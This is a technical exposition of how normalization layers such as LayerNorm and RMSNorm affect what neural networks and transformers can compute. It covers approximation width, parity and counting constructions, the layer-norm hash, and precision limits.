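| After the activation | unbounded, such as ReLU | N + 1 | N + 2 |
| After the activation | bounded, such as tanh | N + r | N + 2r |
| Before it, with a gain | any continuous function | N + 1 | N + 2 |
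| Before it, without a gain | ReLU and others that satisfy φ(λt) = λφ(t) for λ ≥ 0 | N + 1 | N + 2 |
| Before it, without a gain | any other continuous function | N + r | N + 2r |

In the rows with a fixed number of extra neurons, increasing M makes the error as small as desired. A bounded activation can't output a large constant, so the construction uses many copies of a small constant. The error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/r for common activations such as tanh.

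The widths N + 1 for RMSNorm and N + 2 for LayerNorm are the smallest that work in every case the theorems cover. Ni and colleagues prove this using the identity function on a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions. An RMSNorm of width N or less must send some line segment of length 1 or more to a single point. The network then gives the same output for the whole segment, so its error is at least 1/2 near one of the ends. LayerNorm fails in the same way at width N + 1 or less.

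The result in the fifth row can't guarantee that a fixed number of extra neurons is enough, and a shifted ReLU gives a counterexample. RMSNorm outputs of width d have length √d, so no coordinate can exceed √d. Suppose the activation is max(0, t − √d) and the normalization just before it has no gain. The activation then outputs zero for every input, so the network is constant. An ordinary network with the same activation can avoid this by adding √d to its biases.

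Ni and colleagues tried to approximate max(0, 2x) for x between −1 and 1 with the fixed activation max(0, t − 10). Without a learned gain, every network up to width d = 100 is constant and has an error of at least 1. Beyond that width, the error of their constructed networks falls roughly in proportion to 1/d. A learned gain removes this limit because it can stretch the outputs past the activation's threshold. Two neurons with RMSNorm, or three with LayerNorm, are then enough.

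The numerical checks agree with the predicted rates. For ReLU followed by normalization, doubling M should divide RMSNorm's error by four and LayerNorm's by two, and the measured rates were close to both. The networks' weights came from the formulas in the proofs, so the checks confirm the algebra but don't show that training would find such weights.

### Transformers already have other nonlinearities

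A transformer is nonlinear even without normalization, because its feed-forward layers contain an activation (often GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU) and its attention contains a softmax. Wide enough feed-forward layers can approximate any continuous function of a token's vector without normalization. The theorems about LN-Nets therefore don't identify any function that transformers in general can compute only with LayerNorm. They leave open whether normalization lets a transformer compute some functions with fewer neurons or layers.

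Transformers usually use a weak form of normalization, which treats each token's vector as a single group. Each LayerNorm or RMSNorm therefore contributes one divisor per token, while a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 applies its activation to 4d separate numbers. When the vector entering the normalization moves along a straight line, a linear function of the output can switch between increasing and decreasing at most once. Headwise QK-norm splits its coordinates into one group per head. Ni and colleagues also point to similar grouped normalizers in RetNet and Mamba-2, two alternatives to the standard transformer.

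The results on preservation don't directly apply to transformers. Ni and colleagues analyse a single hidden layer and exclude residual connections, and the normalization in a pre-norm transformer sits one linear layer earlier than in their second arrangement. Still, the large constant should also work in a transformer. Suppose that every token embedding has the same large number in one coordinate, and that no layer writes to that coordinate. Every RMSNorm then divides by nearly the same number for every token, and the next weights can compensate. A transformer could make its normalizations almost linear this way, using one dimension of the residual stream, or two with LayerNorm. If so, normalization does very little to limit what a transformer can compute at the widths of large models.

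Grouped normalization has had only small trials in transformers. In 2024, Ni and colleagues replaced every LayerNorm in a German-to-English translation model with grouped normalization. The model's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 35.01 to 35.23 over five seeds. In a small vision transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.81 to 89.26 percent.

The later experiments in *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* test memorization separately from ordinary performance. Ni and colleagues replaced either the LayerNorms or the GELUs in vision transformers with grouped normalization, then trained the models on 20,000 randomly labelled images and also on correctly labelled ones.

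| Vision transformer | Random labels fitted (percent) | Test accuracy with true labels (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm and GELU | 48.2 | 71.6 |
| Grouped normalization instead of LayerNorm | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| Grouped normalization instead of GELU | 73.7 | 69.7 |

Each figure is the best three-seed average among the configurations tried, which favours designs with more configurations. The random-label results also vary a lot; for example, one run of the unchanged model reached 72.8 percent. The last row is the most informative about normalization as a nonlinearity, because the model had no GELU in its feed-forward layers and lost only 1.9 points of test accuracy. Replacing LayerNorm improved memorization but added less than one point of accuracy on true labels, so a shortage of nonlinearity was probably not what limited the original model.

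## Deciding parity in long strings by amplifying small differences

The XOR problem in the previous section is the two-symbol case of PARITY, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A related problem, FIRST, is to decide only whether the string begins with a 1. In both, changing a single symbol can reverse the answer, however long the string is. This is difficult for a transformer because softmax attention averages over all the symbols, so the effect of any one symbol shrinks as the string grows. Radial scaling can amplify that small effect back to full size.

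### One symbol among n

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) shows that a single symbol has little effect on a transformer's output when the string is long. The result applies to transformers with softmax attention, fixed weights and position embeddings of bounded size. It also requires every function applied to a single token's vector to be Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Under these conditions, replacing one symbol other than the last changes the final output by at most C/n, where n is the length of the string and C depends on the weights and the number of layers, but not on n.

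The reason is the limit on softmax described earlier. When scores are bounded, as they are here, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If all scores lie between −A and A, no weight exceeds e^(2A)/(n − 1). For A = 2, that is 5.5 percent in a string of 1,001 symbols and 0.055 percent in one of 100,001. A changed symbol affects other tokens only through weights of this size, so their vectors change by an amount of order 1/n. Later layers can multiply these changes by constants, but the number of layers is fixed, so the changes remain of order 1/n.

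The lemma limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy. Two strings that differ in one symbol have opposite parities, yet the network's outputs for them are almost equal. It can still classify both correctly if the probability it gives for odd parity is just above one half for the odd string and just below for the even one. As n grows, its cross-entropy, the average penalty for the probabilities it assigns, rises towards 1 bit per string, the same as if it gave each parity a probability of one half. Hahn points out that a recurrent network doesn't have this problem, since it can keep the parity so far in its state and flip it at every 1.

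### Two hand-built networks

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that decides PARITY correctly at every length. They put a special token at position 0 and read the answer there. Let n now count that token too, and let k be the number of 1s. The embedding of position i contains the fraction i/n and a sign, which is +1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones. Without normalization, the network works as follows:

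1. The first attention layer averages uniformly over all tokens, which gives every token the numbers k/n and 1/n.
2. The first feed-forward layer computes (max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1))/n at each position i. This is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else, so it marks position k.
3. The second attention layer has two heads, one favouring odd positions and the other even positions. Both read the mark, and the network subtracts the second reading from the first. The result is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

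The string 10110 has three 1s and n = 6, so the network marks position 3 with 1/6. With the heads' strength c set to 1, the odd head gives that position a weight of 0.294 and the even head gives it 0.040. The difference, multiplied by 1/6, is 0.042, which the output layer turns into a probability of 0.511 that the number of 1s is odd.

For even n, the result always has magnitude 2·tanh(c)/n², so it shrinks faster than the lemma requires. At n = 1,000 and c = 1, the magnitude is 0.0000015 and the probability is 0.5000004.

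The network for FIRST is simpler. A feed-forward layer marks position 1 if it holds a 1, and an attention head gives that position a weight of e^c/(e^c + n − 1). The output is plus or minus half this weight, so it shrinks like 1/n. Chiang and Cholak ran both networks on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and neither made a mistake.

### Storing the answer as a pair

In both networks the result has the right sign but is too small, so normalization suits this problem. Suppose the last vector contains only the answer, stored as the pair (δ, −δ) with δ = 1/n. With epsilon set to zero, LayerNorm acts on this pair as the sign function from the previous section. It returns (1, −1) whether n is ten or a million, and would return (−1, 1) if δ were negative. An output weight of 5 then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.993 at every length. Hahn's lemma doesn't apply because LayerNorm without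 epsilon isn't Lipschitz-continuous. Near zero, an arbitrarily small change in δ can flip the output.

Chiang and Cholak reach this situation in two steps. First, they store every value x together with −x, so that each vector has mean zero and centring does nothing. LayerNorm then only rescales the vector by a positive factor, which can't change the final decision because their feed-forward layers have no biases, so the factor only makes the result larger or smaller. Second, they add a layer that cancels every coordinate except the answer and its negative. They prove that if any transformer with epsilon-free LayerNorm recognizes a set of strings, the second step can be used to build another that recognizes the same set with cross-entropy as low as desired.

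The cancelling is essential because normalization divides every entry of a vector by the same number. In (0.001, −0.001, 1, −1), the large pair sets that number, so the small pair grows only to (0.0014, −0.0014).

Chiang and Cholak use post-norm. The cancelling is harder in a pre-norm transformer, because a layer that reads only a rescaled copy of the residual stream can't cancel the stream's coordinates exactly unless the scaling factor is known. A network could make the factor known by keeping the stream's length constant up to that layer, but this is an extra demand on the design.

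Yang and colleagues give a recipe that shrinks the other coordinates instead of cancelling them. If every coordinate is at least δ in size, a feed-forward layer can clip each one to the range from −δ to δ by computing

max(0, x + δ) − max(0, x − δ) − δ.

With epsilon set to zero, normalization then turns every coordinate into 1 or −1. In the recipe, δ is a fixed bias, so a network that handles strings of every length would have to take δ from the token's vector instead, for example from a coordinate that holds 1/n.

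Yang and colleagues also require the vector to have mean zero, but that isn't quite enough for LayerNorm, because clipping can shift the mean. For example, (3δ, −δ, −δ, −δ) has mean zero, but clipping turns it into (δ, −δ, −δ, −δ), for which LayerNorm returns (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). Storing each value with its negative avoids the problem. RMSNorm doesn't need the mean-zero condition and returns (1, −1, −1, −1) for the same clipped vector.

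Pairs also store truth values safely. If true is 1 and false is 0, LayerNorm with a positive epsilon sends both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0) to zero, so four true statements become indistinguishable from four false ones. Storing true as the pair (1, −1) and false as (−1, 1) avoids this, because every combination of truth values then has mean zero and root mean square 1, and normalization leaves it unchanged. Of the seven representations that Yang and colleagues compare, only this one has both a fixed mean and a fixed variance. With RMSNorm, a single coordinate of 1 or −1 is enough to store each truth value.

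### What epsilon takes away

Real implementations use a positive epsilon, which turns the first coordinate of the normalized pair into

δ/√(δ² + ε).

The table gives its value for ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 1/n. The last two columns show the result of passing the pair through two or three normalizations in a row, as would happen in a post-norm transformer whose remaining layers add nothing.

| n | One normalization | Two | Three |
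|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9995 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0995 | 0.9995 |

One normalization can multiply a signal by at most 1/√ε, or about 316. Signals much larger than 0.003 come out near full size, while smaller ones stay in proportion to δ. This limit affects PARITY at shorter lengths than one would expect from the table, because the signal for its answer shrinks like 1/n². At n = 1,000, one normalization would raise the value of 0.0000015 from the network above to only 0.0005.

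With a positive epsilon, LayerNorm is Lipschitz-continuous and Hahn's lemma holds again, though with a much larger constant. Chiang and Cholak's measurements on 1,000 random strings per length agree with this. For both problems, cross-entropy rises quickly towards 1 bit without normalization. A positive epsilon lowers it, but it still grows with length and approaches 1 bit. With epsilon at zero, cross-entropy doesn't depend on length.

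The lemma is about what happens as n grows without limit, so it implies little about any particular maximum length. Two extra normalizations are enough to amplify a 1/n signal to a usable size at a million symbols, as the table shows, and larger weights before a normalization would also work.

### What training finds

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers on both problems. The models had the same numbers of layers and heads as the hand-built networks, the same position embeddings, and LayerNorm with an epsilon of 10⁻⁵. Chiang and Cholak tried many other settings too, but no model learned PARITY.

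To see why, they started from their own solution, with epsilon at zero, and varied the one weight that computes k/n. The network is perfect when this weight is 1. As the weight moves away from 1, cross-entropy oscillates so rapidly that gradient descent would have little chance of returning it to 1. The oscillation occurs because changing the weight shifts the position that the network marks. If the string has 500 ones and the weight is 1.002, the network marks position 501 and gives the wrong answer. At 1.004 it marks position 502, and the answer happens to be right.

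The models did learn FIRST, but they didn't generalize well to longer strings, even with normalization. After training on strings of length 10, they did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000, and training on strings of length 300 still didn't make them perfect. In the hand-built network, every position except the first contributes exactly zero to the answer. In a trained network, the other positions are likely to contribute a little, and in a long string their total can outweigh the first symbol. Normalization can't correct this because it amplifies a wrong answer as much as a right one.

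Multiplying all attention scores by ln n solved the problem. In the hand-built network with c = 1, this gives the first position slightly more than half of the attention at every length. With this change, models trained at any of the lengths tested reached perfect accuracy at length 1,000. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the same change improved a model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones from 11.4 to 12.4 BLEU. FIRST therefore doesn't need amplification by normalization, and in these experiments normalization alone wasn't enough to make the learned solution generalize.

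### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain transformers' difficulty with PARITY through average sensitivity, the expected number of symbols in a random string of length n that would each change the answer if flipped. Average sensitivity is n for PARITY, 1 for FIRST, and of order √n for MAJORITY, which asks whether the 1s outnumber the 0s.

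Their first result puts a price on sensitivity. For each normalization, take the largest factor 1/√(σ² + ε) at any position, and add 1 for technical reasons. The product of these numbers over all layers is the "blowup". If S is the average sensitivity and H the number of heads per layer, then

C × (average of blowup²) ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n.

C depends on the weights and grows exponentially with the size of the query and key matrices after the first layer. The right-hand side grows roughly like √n for PARITY, so longer strings require larger weights or more amplification. It doesn't grow for FIRST or MAJORITY. The bound is probably far from tight, since the only amplification known to suffice is much larger. The last normalization in Chiang and Cholak's network multiplies its input by a factor of order n². *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) proves that counting in models without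 feed-forward layers similarly requires weights that grow with length, at a rate that depends on where the normalization sits.

The second result concerns learning more directly. Hahn and Rofin change all the weights by a small random amount and measure the average squared change in the output. They prove that, for a wide transformer that answers PARITY with exactly 1 or −1, this average is at least close to 1 on sufficiently long strings, however small the change in the weights. A network that always outputs 0 also has a squared error of 1, so on long enough strings the slightly changed transformer is on average no better than that network. Every solution to PARITY therefore lies in a very narrow minimum of the loss when the strings are long.

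The hole is so narrow because of amplification. A normalization can enlarge a difference of one millionth only if everything else in its input has cancelled. Without epsilon, it turns (0.000001, −0.000001, 0, 0) into (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0). If a small error in the weights leaves 0.001 and −0.001 in the last two places, the 1.41 becomes 0.0014, a thousand times smaller. Hahn and Rofin's proof relies on the same effect, since random changes to the weights usually destroy the large blowup that a sensitive function needs.

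Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of one length at a time, from 4 to 30, and kept only the runs that converged. Some of these learned PARITY. They measured the sharpness of each minimum as the average change in output under small random changes to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the less sensitive functions.

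Hahn and Rofin also followed 39 successful runs at length 25. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moment that sharpness jumped, and blowup rose slightly but abruptly. While weight decay then shrank the weights, blowup grew exponentially, as the trade-off predicts. This is the best evidence that trained models use amplification for parity, at least at short lengths. It is still a correlation, because they didn't limit blowup to see whether learning would fail.

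The difficulty disappears when the model can output intermediate results, starting with the parity of the first symbol, then of the first two, and so on. Each step then depends only on the previous output and one new symbol. With these intermediate steps, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300. Hahn and Rofin's theory covers models whose tokens attend in both directions, and it describes the loss landscape but doesn't prove where training ends up in it.

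Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measure what fraction of weight settings solves a problem perfectly at length n when every weight ranges over a fixed interval. In one-layer models without normalization but with scores multiplied by ln n, this fraction stays constant for FIRST, given a suitable position encoding, and falls like 1/(n ln n) for MAJORITY. Models trained on strings of up to 51 symbols reached 100 percent accuracy on FIRST and 82.6 percent on MAJORITY at length 511.

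For PARITY, the fraction is exactly zero once n exceeds the number of hidden neurons by more than one, because the answer must flip each time the count of 1s rises by one and each hidden neuron can add only one bend to the output. This agrees with Hahn and Rofin's account, but it doesn't explain why deeper models fail, since a one-layer model has no solution to find on long strings. Zhu and Chiang leave the effect of normalization on these fractions for later work.

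Normalization may help more with problems less delicate than parity. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) trained very small transformers on the set complement task, identifying which elements of a fixed set are missing from the input. With a set of nine elements, every design with some form of post-norm could handle longer inputs after training on inputs of three elements or more. Peri-norm models could do so after training on inputs of two or more. This is expected if normalization restores signals that attention has diluted.

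### Parity without normalization

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute PARITY. Any function it computes has average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n, far below PARITY's average sensitivity of n. Chiang and Cholak's network computes PARITY with two layers, so two is the minimum.

The one-layer model in this proof has no normalization, but the argument should extend to models that have it. The proof requires only that a fixed formula, built from additions, multiplications and comparisons, connects the attention averages to the answer. Such a formula can also express the division by a square root that normalization uses. Normalization would then not reduce the number of layers needed here.

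Kozachinskiy and colleagues also show that confident answers don't require normalization. Their four-layer softmax-attention transformer has no LayerNorm. In the basic case, it makes position k outscore every other position by a margin that grows like n⁶, then determines whether k is even or odd. On long strings, its output is within 0.1 of 1 or −1. Hahn's lemma doesn't rule this out, because the position embeddings grow without limit, roughly like the tenth power of the position.

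Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue that polynomial growth makes the network practical to implement. That seems optimistic, because the embeddings reach about 10³⁰ at position 1,000 and exceed the largest number the standard 32-bit format can hold beyond about position 7,000. The embeddings do work for any string length and in models whose tokens attend only to earlier positions, whereas Chiang and Cholak's embedding i/n depends on the length of the whole string.

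### RMSNorm and rounding

None of these constructions needs centring. Chiang and Cholak double their network from 9 to 18 coordinates solely to cancel it. One extra coordinate, equal to minus the sum of the others, would have been enough, and with RMSNorm no extra coordinates would be needed. RMSNorm can also amplify an answer stored in a single coordinate. If all the others are zero, it turns δ into √d or −√d, depending on the sign of δ. The amplification comes entirely from radial scaling, and a positive epsilon weakens it in RMSNorm as it does in LayerNorm.

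Setting epsilon to zero would still leave rounding errors. Floating-point formats store very small numbers accurately, so a δ of one millionth stored on its own is harmless in 32 bits. Rounding matters earlier, when the PARITY network compares k/n with i/n to find position k. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring numbers between one half and one are 1/256 apart. In strings longer than 256 symbols, some neighbouring fractions therefore round to the same value, and later amplification cannot recover the difference. In the 32-bit format this happens only beyond about 16 million symbols, if the averages themselves are accurate enough.

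Rounding can also make decisions sharper. Yang and colleagues note that a feed-forward layer can only approximate a sudden step from 0 to 1, because its output has to rise over some short interval. If the number format rounds everything in that interval to zero, the step becomes exact. Softmax also selects exactly the top-scoring tokens when attention scores are large enough that the weights of all the others round to zero. So on a real machine, some of the sharp decisions that the theory gets from normalization without epsilon could come from the number format instead.

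## Comparing and counting when only direction survives

Hand-built transformers often count by averaging. If each token carries a number and a head attends equally to all tokens so far, then at position i the head outputs x/i, where x is the sum of those numbers. The division makes it harder for a later layer to compare sums from different positions. Suppose each opening bracket carries 1 and each closing bracket carries −1, so that x is the nesting depth.

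| Position i | Symbol | Depth x | Head output x/i | Layer-norm hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1 | (0.50, 0.50, −0.50, −0.50) |
| 2 | ( | 2 | 1 | (0.63, 0.32, −0.63, −0.32) |
| 3 | ( | 3 | 1 | (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22) |
| 4 | ) | 2 | 0.5 | (0.63, 0.32, −0.63, −0.32) |
| 5 | ( | 3 | 0.6 | (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22) |

The first three positions have different depths but the same head output. Positions 3 and 5 have the same depth but different outputs.

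Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, remove the denominator with a device they call the layer-norm hash, shown in the last column. A second head averages the value 1 for the first token and 0 for all others, which gives 1/i. The network then normalizes the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i). This vector has mean zero and length √(2x² + 2)/i, so scaling it to length 1 gives

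φ_x = (x, 1, −x, −1)/√(2x² + 2).

The position i has cancelled, and the direction that remains depends only on x.

To compare two sums q and k, a head takes the dot product of their hashes:

φ_q · φ_k = (qk + 1)/√((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

Since (q² + 1)(k² + 1) = (qk + 1)² + (q − k)², it follows that

1 − (φ_q · φ_k)² = (q − k)²/((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

The dot product is therefore 1 when q = k and smaller otherwise. A head with query φ_q ranks the keys that match q above all others, wherever they are in the text. If x could take only a few values, a network could compare them by giving each its own coordinate, but the hash needs only four coordinates for any number of values.

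### How close neighbouring counts come

The hash needs only four coordinates, but they leave little room to keep counts apart. It turns x into the angle arctan x, so all counts from zero upwards lie within a quarter turn, and large ones crowd together near its end. The table shows how far the dot product of the hashes of neighbouring counts falls below 1. The last column gives the factor by which a softmax head must multiply its scores to give the matching key 99 times the weight of the neighbouring one.

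| Counts | Shortfall from 1 | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.0029 | 1,600 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.000041 | 110,000 |
| 100 and 101 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 940 million |
| 1,000 and 1,001 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 trillion |

For comparison, a head with QK-norm, 128 dimensions and gains of 1 has a factor of about 11.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, give a bound for any two different integers between 0 and T. Their dot product is at most

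1 − 1/(4(T² + 1)²).

The shortfall thus shrinks no faster than 1/T⁴, so a number format needs about 4 log₂ T bits to represent it. Theorists consider this modest because precision in many of their models grows with the logarithm of the input length, but real formats have fixed precision. Even if a computer rounded only the final dot product, 4 and 5 would be indistinguishable in bfloat16. The same failure would begin at about 64 in the 32-bit format and at just under 10,000 in the 64-bit format.

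The hash vectors for 100 and 101 remain easy to tell apart, since their second coordinates, 0.00707 and 0.00700, differ by one percent. A feed-forward layer that receives both could subtract one from the other. Attention loses this information when it reduces the comparison to one score, because a small angle between two vectors changes their dot product only in proportion to the angle's square.

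Merrill and Sabharwal avoid the sharpness problem by assuming saturated attention, which averages over the top-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, however small the gap in scores. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove that softmax attention with logarithmic precision can imitate saturated attention exactly if we can choose a different temperature (the number that divides the scores) for each input length. They leave open whether one set of parameters could do this for every length. For the hash, the temperature would have to fall roughly as 1/T⁴.

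### Which normalization the hash needs

The hash does not need centring. The vector includes negated copies only to give it mean zero, and Merrill and Sabharwal remark that RMSNorm is enough. With RMSNorm the copies can be dropped, leaving only the pair (x/i, 1/i) to normalize. The first output is then, up to a constant factor, the S-shaped curve that Ni and colleagues used as an activation function.

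The hash needs a normalization that acts on these few coordinates alone. Ordinary pre-norm acts on the whole residual stream vector, so a large constant in another coordinate would keep i from cancelling. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume "projected pre-norm", in which each layer applies a linear map to the stream before normalizing it and can thus select particular coordinates. They credit David Chiang with noticing that an earlier version of their paper didn't match standard pre-norm.

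This assumption is less artificial than it was in 2023. Li and colleagues point out that peri-norm can replace the projection, because it normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the stream. Headwise QK-norm should also work for lookups, since it normalizes after a learned matrix has selected from the stream, but its limit on attention sharpness and the rotation that often follows it would make lookups harder.

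The derivation also sets epsilon to zero. With the usual value of 10⁻⁵, a depth of 3 at position 10 has a hash of length almost exactly 1. At position 10,000, the vector (0.0003, 0.0001, −0.0003, −0.0001) is so short that its hash has length 0.07. That token's score against a query for depth 3 would then be 0.07, well below the 0.997 for a token of depth 4 near the start. Multiplying x/i and 1/i by a large weight before the normalization makes the method work on longer inputs, but no fixed weight is enough for every length.

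### Looking things up in a simulated machine

Merrill and Sabharwal designed the hash for proofs about chain of thought, the intermediate tokens that a language model writes and then reads back before it answers. Without these tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth threshold circuits. Most complexity theorists believe that this class excludes some problems that finite automata can solve, even though these machines read a string one symbol at a time and store only which of finitely many states they are in.

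With chain of thought, a transformer can simulate any automaton by generating one token per state. It computes each new state from the current one, which is its latest token, and the next unread input symbol. The k-th generated token must therefore find input position k. Averaging over the generated tokens yields 1/k, while input position j has computed 1/j. The network normalizes (1/k, 1, −1/k, −1) to form the query and (1/j, 1, −1/j, −1) to form each key, so the best match is at j = k.

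Simulating a Turing machine is harder, because the machine also writes on a tape and later reads what it wrote. Each generated token records one step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the machine's read-write head moved. An attention head averages the moves so far, which gives the tape position divided by i. The hash removes the denominator, and another attention head looks for earlier steps at the same tape position. If there are several, that attention head must choose the latest, since later writes replace earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore add a small recency bonus to the attention score. The bonus has to stay below 1/(2i⁴), or a recent write to a neighbouring cell could score higher than the latest write to the current cell.

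With the bonus, the construction needs even more numerical precision than with the hash alone. After the fourth step, the bonus at step i is built from 6/(100 · i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3)). At step 1,000, the bonuses of consecutive steps differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the spacing of 64-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. The theorem still holds because it assumes precision that grows with the length of the computation. It shows that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine using as many intermediate tokens as the machine takes steps. With polynomially many tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those a Turing machine solves in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that this does not mean training would find such weights.

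The hash also allows some arithmetic. If φ_v has first coordinates s₁ and s₂, then v = s₁/s₂. Li and colleagues use this to turn the hash of v into the hash of av + b for fixed a and b, by normalizing

(as₁ + bs₂, s₂, −as₁ − bs₂, −s₂).

Swapping s₁ and s₂ gives the hash of 1/v. To halve an integer v and round down, a head uses the query φ_{v−1} and the key φ_{2j} at each position j. When v is 4, the query φ_3 lies between the keys φ_2 and φ_4, and its dot products with them are 0.990 and 0.997. The head picks φ_4, which is at j = 2, the correct answer. This works because the directions crowd together as the numbers grow, so the even number just above an odd query is always nearer in angle than the one just below it.

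Li and colleagues use these operations to simulate a machine with random-access memory, in which a program can read any cell in one step. This is closer to how people write algorithms and avoids the time a Turing machine spends moving along its tape. The model stores each write as the hash of an address together with the hash of a value. Simulating a program of t steps takes on the order of t log² t generated tokens, or t log t without multiplication and division. Converting between hashes and binary digits takes many successive halvings, so these constructions need a standard transformer extended with either a recurrent layer or a chain of thought made of vectors instead of tokens.

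They also give a construction without the hash, which stores every number as a vector of its binary digits. If the digits are written as 1 and −1, two equal 20-digit numbers have a dot product of 20, and two different ones have a dot product of at most 18. The hash leaves a gap of only 5 × 10⁻²⁵ for numbers near one million, but it keeps the width fixed, while the binary vectors must lengthen as the numbers do. Chain-of-thought simulation therefore does not depend on the hash in general.

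Svete and colleagues ask more broadly which design choices affect what transformers can compute. They study padded transformers, whose input ends in many filler tokens that provide room for parallel computation. With constant precision and enough width to distinguish all positions, these transformers compute the same functions as AC⁰, constant-depth circuits without threshold gates. With growing precision they reach TC⁰, regardless of width and with either softmax or saturated attention. They compare attention type, precision, width, depth and how uniform the models are across input lengths. Normalization isn't among these factors, so the robustness they find doesn't show whether a given construction would work without it.

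One of their constructions suggests a substitute for the hash when the numbers to match are positions. It encodes position n as the pair (√(1/n), √(1 − 1/n)), which has length 1. For positions 100 and 101, the dot product falls short of 1 by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, about 25 times the hash's shortfall. But this code comes from position embeddings computed in advance, while the hash also works for sums that depend on the input.

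### When the count is a length

The hash relies on normalization to discard length, but this also erases any count stored as a vector's length. For example, if a layer adds the same vector C once for every space in a sentence, n spaces produce nC, and RMSNorm returns the same output for three spaces as for three hundred.

A constant reference vector A prevents this. The direction of A + nC changes with n, from A's direction at n = 0 towards C's as n grows. If A and C are perpendicular and ω is the length of C divided by that of A, the angle from A is

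θ_n = arctan(ωn).

When ω = 1, this is the layer-norm hash, with the coordinate 1/i as the reference. Making A much longer than nC has the same effect as the large constant that Ni and colleagues append to make normalization almost linear.

The reference must meet three conditions. The first is that it must not be parallel to C, because if it were, at most two different outputs would remain. With LayerNorm, this condition applies after centring. For example, the vector (1 + n, 1, 1) has the reference (1, 1, 1). Centring removes this reference, so LayerNorm outputs (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) for every n ≥ 1. RMSNorm keeps the reference, so its output changes with n.

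The reference must also be divided by the same number as the count. If averaging turns x into x/i but leaves the reference at 1, normalizing (x/i, 1) preserves the fraction x/i, not the count. Finally, A must be the same for every input. If A doubles when n doubles, the direction doesn't change.

### What counting costs at each placement

*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* works out how long a model's trained vectors must be to read such a count. The task is to count the spaces in a sentence of up to L characters, followed by one end token that supplies the reference. The model has a single attention head with identity matrices for queries, keys and values, and no feed-forward layer or residual connection. Its prediction is the dot product of the output vector with a learned read-out vector, rounded to the nearest integer. The required length is the smallest number B such that some model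 counts correctly up to L with no trained vector longer than B.

| Attention and normalization | Growth of B with L, at fixed dimension d |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, no normalization | constant |
| Softmax, LayerNorm after attention with learned gain | L^(3/4) |
| Softmax, no normalization | L |
| Softmax, LayerNorm before attention with learned gain and bias | L |
| Softmax, LayerNorm after attention without gain | L^(3/2) |
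| Softmax, LayerNorm before attention without gain | impossible beyond a length of order e^√d |

Linear attention here uses the scores directly as weights, without dividing by their total. Each space then adds the same vector to the output, so one fixed model counts exactly at every length. Placing LayerNorm after linear attention only makes counting harder in this setting. The resources needed grow at the same rates as with softmax, and exact counting becomes impossible, although rounding still gives the right answer.

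With softmax attention, something already divides by a total. Let γ be the end token's attention weight relative to one space. On a sentence of n spaces, the unnormalized construction predicts

γn/(n + γ).

For the estimate to be within one half of the true count at n = 100, γ must be about 20,000. Each additional space then moves the output by only about 1/20,000 of the distance between two embeddings, and the read-out has to scale that change back up to 1. In general, the required magnification grows as L².

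A LayerNorm after attention cancels the softmax total, since it divides count and reference alike, and substitutes its own divisor. The prediction becomes

n/√(1 + ω²n²).

At n = 100 and ω = 1/1,000 this is 99.504, which is just close enough to 100. The magnification is now only 1,000, or L^(3/2) in general. It is smaller because the softmax divisor grows in proportion to n/γ, while the new divisor grows with the square of ωn, which is tiny when ωn is small.

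Normalization lowers the required magnification from order L² to order L^(3/2), but it can require a longer read-out vector. Without normalization, the lengths of the space embedding and the read-out vector multiply, so each must be of order L. Normalization discards the embedding's length, so the read-out vector alone must have a length of order L^(3/2). A learned gain provides a second factor, so the gain and the read-out vector each need a length of only order L^(3/4).

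This last rate, the lowest for softmax attention, is low in large part because the gain is one more vector that can share the magnification. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* presents the rate as surprising, but a gain doesn't require a normalization. If the unnormalized model had one too, three vectors would share the factor L², and each would need a length of only L^(2/3), which is less than L^(3/4). It is fairer to conclude that normalizing after softmax attention reduces the necessary magnification from L² to L^(3/2).

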